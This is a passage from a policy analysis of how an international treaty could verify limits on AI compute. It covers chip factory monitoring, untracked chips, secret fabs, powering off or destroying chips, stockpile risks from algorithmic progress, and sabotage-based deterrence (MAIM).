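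The best argument for closing chip factories is that they take years to rebuild. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned the world's AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for a dangerous AI project. But Scher and colleagues chose monitoring as a compromise, because it preserves safe uses of AI and they think strong verification and enforcement would be enough.

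Governments could instead close only the lines that serve AI. Shutting advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) lines would stop most AI chip production but spare most phone chips. It would also reduce the danger of a sudden withdrawal from the treaty. A government that seized a running supply chain would get the chips already in progress, some only days from completion, whereas one that had to restart closed lines would wait months for its first chips.

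However, the industry can expand packaging quickly. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. A country with the right engineers and equipment could probably replace closed packaging lines much sooner than a processor factory. Closing the lines would also leave hospitals and other permitted users unable to replace worn-out AI chips.

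A closed production line inside a working factory is also harder to verify than an empty building. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a factory has shut down. If only one line stopped, the factory would still use power and receive deliveries, so inspectors would need to seal the machines and visit regularly.

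Monitored operation is therefore the better choice for processor factories as long as inspectors have good access. Closing packaging and HBM lines makes more sense if governments want to stop the growth of AI computing or can't prevent smuggling. Scher and colleagues suggest a ban on new AI chips as a fallback if smuggling can't be prevented. Inspectors would still have to check that the remaining lines weren't making AI chips.

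### Chips already sold

Factory monitoring can't account for chips that left before it began. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but has located only about 15 per cent of the total in specific data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million chips, ten times as many as in the example data centre, would remain unaccounted for.

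TSMC's production records could at least show how many chips inspectors need to find. Cankaya wants the company to publish a cryptographic commitment to its full list of chip identifiers, like the commitments proposed for data-centre jobs, so that nobody could secretly alter the list afterwards. He suggests doing this now, before a treaty gives anyone a strong motive to falsify the records.

The commitment can't show where the chips went or whether the original list was complete. Cankaya considers a false list far-fetched for chips TSMC has already made, because someone would have had to plan the deception before governments cared much about secret production. That argument is reasonable for old chips but much weaker for chips made after treaty talks begin.

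### China's factories and older processes

China is building its own AI chip industry. According to SemiAnalysis, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has processed tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI chips, using less advanced technology than TSMC's best. Huawei also obtained thousands of advanced TSMC wafers through other Chinese firms, which exploited weak checks on the final customer. As Chinese production grows, inspectors will learn less about the world's supply from TSMC's records alone.

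If China joined the treaty, Article VI would apply to SMIC as well, and SMIC would have to stop any AI chip production that inspectors couldn't track. SemiAnalysis reports that an overhead track carries wafers between two of SMIC's factories. Inspectors would have to treat the two as a single site, because a team watching the gate of one could miss wafers that left through the other. If China stayed out, other governments could only restrict its equipment imports and estimate its output from outside.

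Chips from older processes are slower, but an owner can compensate by using more of them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. If algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, in about two years chips a tenth as fast as today's could do the job that today's chips do now. Governments could extend monitoring to older factories, but there are many more of them and they mostly do ordinary civilian work. Monitoring HBM may be more practical, because AI chips from older processes also benefit from fast memory.

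### Could a state build a secret chip factory?

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Anyone who tried would need EUV machines from ASML, or another way to print very fine circuits, along with a hidden source of memory and packaging.

Wasil and colleagues think satellites could detect a chip factory by its appearance and heat. Inspectors could also look for purchases. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes tracing critical tools and components through the supply chain. Customs records, large payments and whistleblowers could also help. UNSCOM relied on similar evidence when it traced Iraq's purchases of growth medium.

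Secret factories are more feasible if simpler chips are enough for a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that even then, a hidden factory would be larger and easier to find than the hidden data centre its chips would supply, so detection would fail at data centres first. Their argument is persuasive about finding buildings, but their analysis doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Each government controls its own customs service and police, so it could hide many of the usual clues.

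A hidden line inside a declared factory seems more likely, because the owner already has the staff, power and supplies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes random inspections of production lines to look for unregistered AI chips, and a register of some manufacturing equipment. Wasil and colleagues add that inspectors could examine chips partway through production, which would help them recognise an AI processor before it reached the packaging plant.

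### Protecting process secrets

Chipmakers have good reason to fear that inspectors could leak their trade secrets. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets of the company's 2-nanometre process. According to Cankaya, investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on company screens. An inspector, or a spy posing as one, could do similar damage if given free access to a factory.

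But inspectors don't need to know how the factory makes its chips. Like the inspectors at Votkinsk, they could do much of their work at the exits, counting wafers, scrap and finished chips. Someone would still have to go inside to look for hidden production lines. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* proposes neutral verification bodies and ways to share data while protecting secrets. It mainly addresses tampering with chips during manufacture, but a neutral body could also inspect production lines and report only whether the counts were consistent.

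Some of the numbers are sensitive. A rival could use a factory's yield to estimate its production costs, and a customer could use it to bargain for a lower price. The neutral body would therefore have to keep the yields secret from the governments that relied on its findings. If it reported a shortfall of 12,000 chips, the accused government would probably demand to see the figures, and the manufacturer would then have to decide whether to disclose its yields to clear its name.

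## Switching off or destroying AI chips

Inspectors may be unable to tell what a data centre is doing with its chips, even if they know exactly how many the factory delivered. In that case, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the owner to power off the site's AI chips and inspectors to confirm continuously that they stay off.

### How the power-off rule would work

Switching the chips off makes the inspectors' job much easier, because they only have to check whether the chips are running. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts, not counting the cooling. If a large share of them were running, the site's power meter would show it.

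The meter could miss a small share of the chips, though. If lights, pumps and office computers use one megawatt, a few hundred running chips would be easy to hide in that load. To prevent this, inspectors could have the owner unplug the servers, then seal the power connections and check the number of chips against the site's register.

The main drawback is cost. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) treats powering off as a last resort because it ends the income from running existing AI models. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the drawbacks. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, so if they last five years, each idle year wastes around $600 million of hardware. Customers also lose the services that ran on it.

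The prospect of losing the use of their chips gives owners a reason to accept closer monitoring. But an honest owner with military secrets to protect would lose as much as a cheat, because the rule applies whenever inspectors can't get enough assurance.

The rule may also be hardest to apply to the United States and China, where it matters most. Article III gives each member of the Executive Council, including these two countries, a veto over the technical body's decisions. As written, either country could apparently block an order to switch off its own chips. The other would then have to accept the uncertainty or take stronger action.

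The draft also lists remote deactivation, which would let the Council disable chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. A version of the treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same power-off rule but doesn't mention remote deactivation.

### Four options for chips that inspectors can't check

Governments could power chips off where they stand, move them to a jointly guarded store, put them to a use that inspectors can verify (if necessary by selling them to another site), or destroy them.

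How quickly an owner could reverse each option depends partly on whether a suitable building is available. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months, and that the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is twelve months. The other times in this table are rough estimates for a site with 100,000 chips.

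| | Time to reverse | Civilian loss | What inspectors still know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored shutdown in place | Hours or days | All use of the chips while they are off | How many chips there are, where they are, and that they are off |
| Removal to a jointly guarded store | Weeks if the old building is ready; 4 to 12 months if the owner has to build one | All use of the chips, plus the cost of moving them | How many chips there are and where, as long as the guards have access |
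| Resale or conversion to verifiable use | Days or weeks | Small for answering questions in text, large for training | How many chips there are, where they are and how they are connected, but not every job they do |
| Destruction | Months to buy new chips; years if governments also restrict production | Permanent | That the listed chips no longer exist |

A monitored shutdown hardly lengthens breakout time. An owner who restored power to 100,000 chips could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours. Inspectors would see the broken seals at once, as they did at Yongbyon in 2002, but governments could do very little in seven hours. A shutdown best suits a temporary problem, such as a faulty monitoring system, at a site whose owner is likely to stay in the treaty.

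The draft treaty requires a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that time, the state must either transfer its larger groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment to control approved by the Executive Council outside its territory, or make them permanently unusable. Finke suggests a notice period of only four months for a similar agreement, so that members could respond if an outsider started building a rival data centre. That would leave much less time to collect the chips. At eight per server, 100,000 H100s fill 12,500 servers, and inspectors would have to count them before and after the move.

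Storing chips under guard gains time only if their owner can't seize them. If the warehouse is in the owner's country, its soldiers could probably empty it within days. Scher and colleagues mention moving AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the treaty. The United States and China would have to find a host they both trusted, and each would send billions of dollars' worth of equipment abroad.

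Another idea is to leave the chips working but let other governments stop them. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would shut the chips off permanently, or chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep running. Civilians would lose much less than if the chips were put in storage, as long as nobody shut them off. But a rival could shut them off during an unrelated crisis, and a hacker who stole the codes might do the same. Governments that rely on AI for defence or hospitals would find that risk hard to accept.

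Resale helps only if the chips end up somewhere easier to inspect. Under the draft treaty, the owner of a small group of chips could move them to a large monitored data centre and keep using them remotely, and governments could encourage the move by offering cheap electricity.

If the chips stay in place, the owner could convert the site by fitting slow links between small groups of chips. This is much easier to undo than the conversion of a chemical weapons plant, whose owner has to destroy the specialised equipment. A chip that could only do inference would be a closer equivalent, but Scher and Thiergart list such chips among the technologies still to be developed.

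For a civilian data centre, conversion is probably the best first choice, followed by a shutdown if inspectors still can't verify the work. Removal or destruction makes more sense when a government seems likely to leave the treaty, because both take longer to reverse.

### What the proposals say about destroying chips

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's existing AI chips but, as with chip factories, chose monitoring instead. Destroying the chips would lengthen the breakout time, but they don't find that clearly worth the loss of all the permitted uses. Their judgement depends heavily on monitoring methods that nobody has tested at full scale, so the power-off rule is very important to their plan.

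Their treaty would still allow the destruction of broken or surplus chips, and of chips belonging to a state that was leaving it. Inspectors would have to supervise the destruction and certify it in writing, and nobody could salvage or resell the parts without permission. These rules would avoid the problem Iraq created in 1991 when it destroyed weapons without witnesses. Governments could also buy broken chips cheaply to prevent their repair.

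Destroying the chips in one data centre achieves little if the owner can buy more. Factories making four million chips a year, roughly the number needed to replace worn-out ones, would take nine days to replace 100,000 destroyed chips. Destruction therefore has to go together with controls on new chips.

Switching off or destroying chips also can't remove copies of a model they have already trained. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors would want to copy the site's logs before a crew shredded the servers, because the logs might be the best remaining evidence of what the site had trained.

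### Why a safe stock may not stay safe

Stored chips lose commercial value as newer ones appear. If the computing power a buyer gets for a dollar rises by 40 per cent a year, then after three years a new chip at the old price does 2.7 times as much work. The stored chip is then worth little more than a third of what it cost, so its owner has less to lose by destroying it.

But a stored chip keeps its original speed, and better algorithms let it do more. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls 27-fold in three years, so about 3,700 chips could then match what 100,000 can do today. Governments that had judged a leftover stock of 3,700 chips harmless would have to reconsider.

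The threefold figure is near the low end of current estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, while Barnett cites estimates from three to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly and finds yearly reductions of between twofold and 400-fold, with a median of about ten. The choice of estimate makes an enormous difference after three years:

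| Yearly fall in computation needed | Fall after three years | Chips that could then match 100,000 today |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 12,500 |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 3,700 |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | about 460 |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 100 |
| 60-fold | 216,000-fold | fewer than one |

The draft treaty leaves groups of 16 H100s unmonitored. If training efficiency triples every year, in about eight years each group could match what 100,000 H100s can do today. With a tenfold yearly gain, it would take less than four years. These estimates ignore practical limits such as memory, which would probably stop a handful of chips from training the largest models.

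The estimates differ partly because researchers have few models to compare, which is why *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes its own direct method as quite unreliable. The estimates also depend on the size of the models. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 estimate of 2.83, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured gain may have come from using more computing power. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones: the switch from an older design to transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data.

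If that is right, a fixed stock of chips would gain less from new algorithms than the usual estimates suggest, because those gains occurred while developers were increasing their computation about fourfold each year. This is somewhat reassuring about small stocks, but the finding relies on extrapolation and covers only the years before reasoning models appeared.

Governments therefore can't set a safe stock once and leave it. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict research on algorithms if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. Governments could also agree at the start to destroy stored chips once they reach a certain age, when their owners would have less reason to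 object.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also try to stop each other's AI projects without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage them. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If the United States and China each expected the other to sabotage any attempt to build a superintelligence first, neither would have much reason to try.

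*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher, describes how such sabotage could escalate. A state might begin by launching cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a rival's model, and in extreme cases might destroy data centres or chip factories. To keep the threat of sabotage from starting an accidental war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the two sides to communicate clearly, observe each other's projects and build data centres away from cities.

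In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called for a moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter" outside the agreement, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* recounts. The draft treaty similarly permits sabotage, seizure and military strikes as a last resort. It requires the attacker to explain publicly what would make it stop and commits other members not to retaliate, but a country outside the treaty would have made no such commitment.

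AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends MAIM on the grounds that states already have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage. A country with the only superintelligence might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless, so those rivals would want to stop it even if no one had proposed MAIM. This incentive is a good reason to expect threats, but it doesn't show that the threats would keep the peace.

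AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that MAIM depends on rivals observing each other's AI projects, and that this is harder than MAIM's authors assume. If inspectors inside a data centre struggle to tell training from inference, a spy agency outside will often do worse. Its government might then miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

The threat might also become harder to carry out in a limited way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Sabotage also has to come early enough. MIRI points out that the idea assumes outsiders can detect a stage of AI progress at which an attack would still prevent a superintelligence. An attack after training might destroy the chips but leave copies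 of the model elsewhere.

Threats of sabotage could also make states less willing to declare their sites. The draft treaty's register would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips in each group, which is much of what an attacker would need. Iran made a similar complaint about inspections after the strikes of June 2025. The register would add little risk for the largest data centres, because satellites can find them anyway. The effect would be much stronger for sites with a few hundred or a few thousand chips, where inspectors depend most on honest declarations.

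A threat aimed only at undeclared or prohibited work could encourage governments to declare their sites, since declaring a site would help to protect it. The draft treaty comes close to this by requiring credible evidence of a violation before an attack. Declaring a site offers less protection under MAIM, because a rival might attack even a fully declared data centre if its owner were too far ahead. A government that expected this would have good reason to spread its chips among smaller sites and keep those sites secret.
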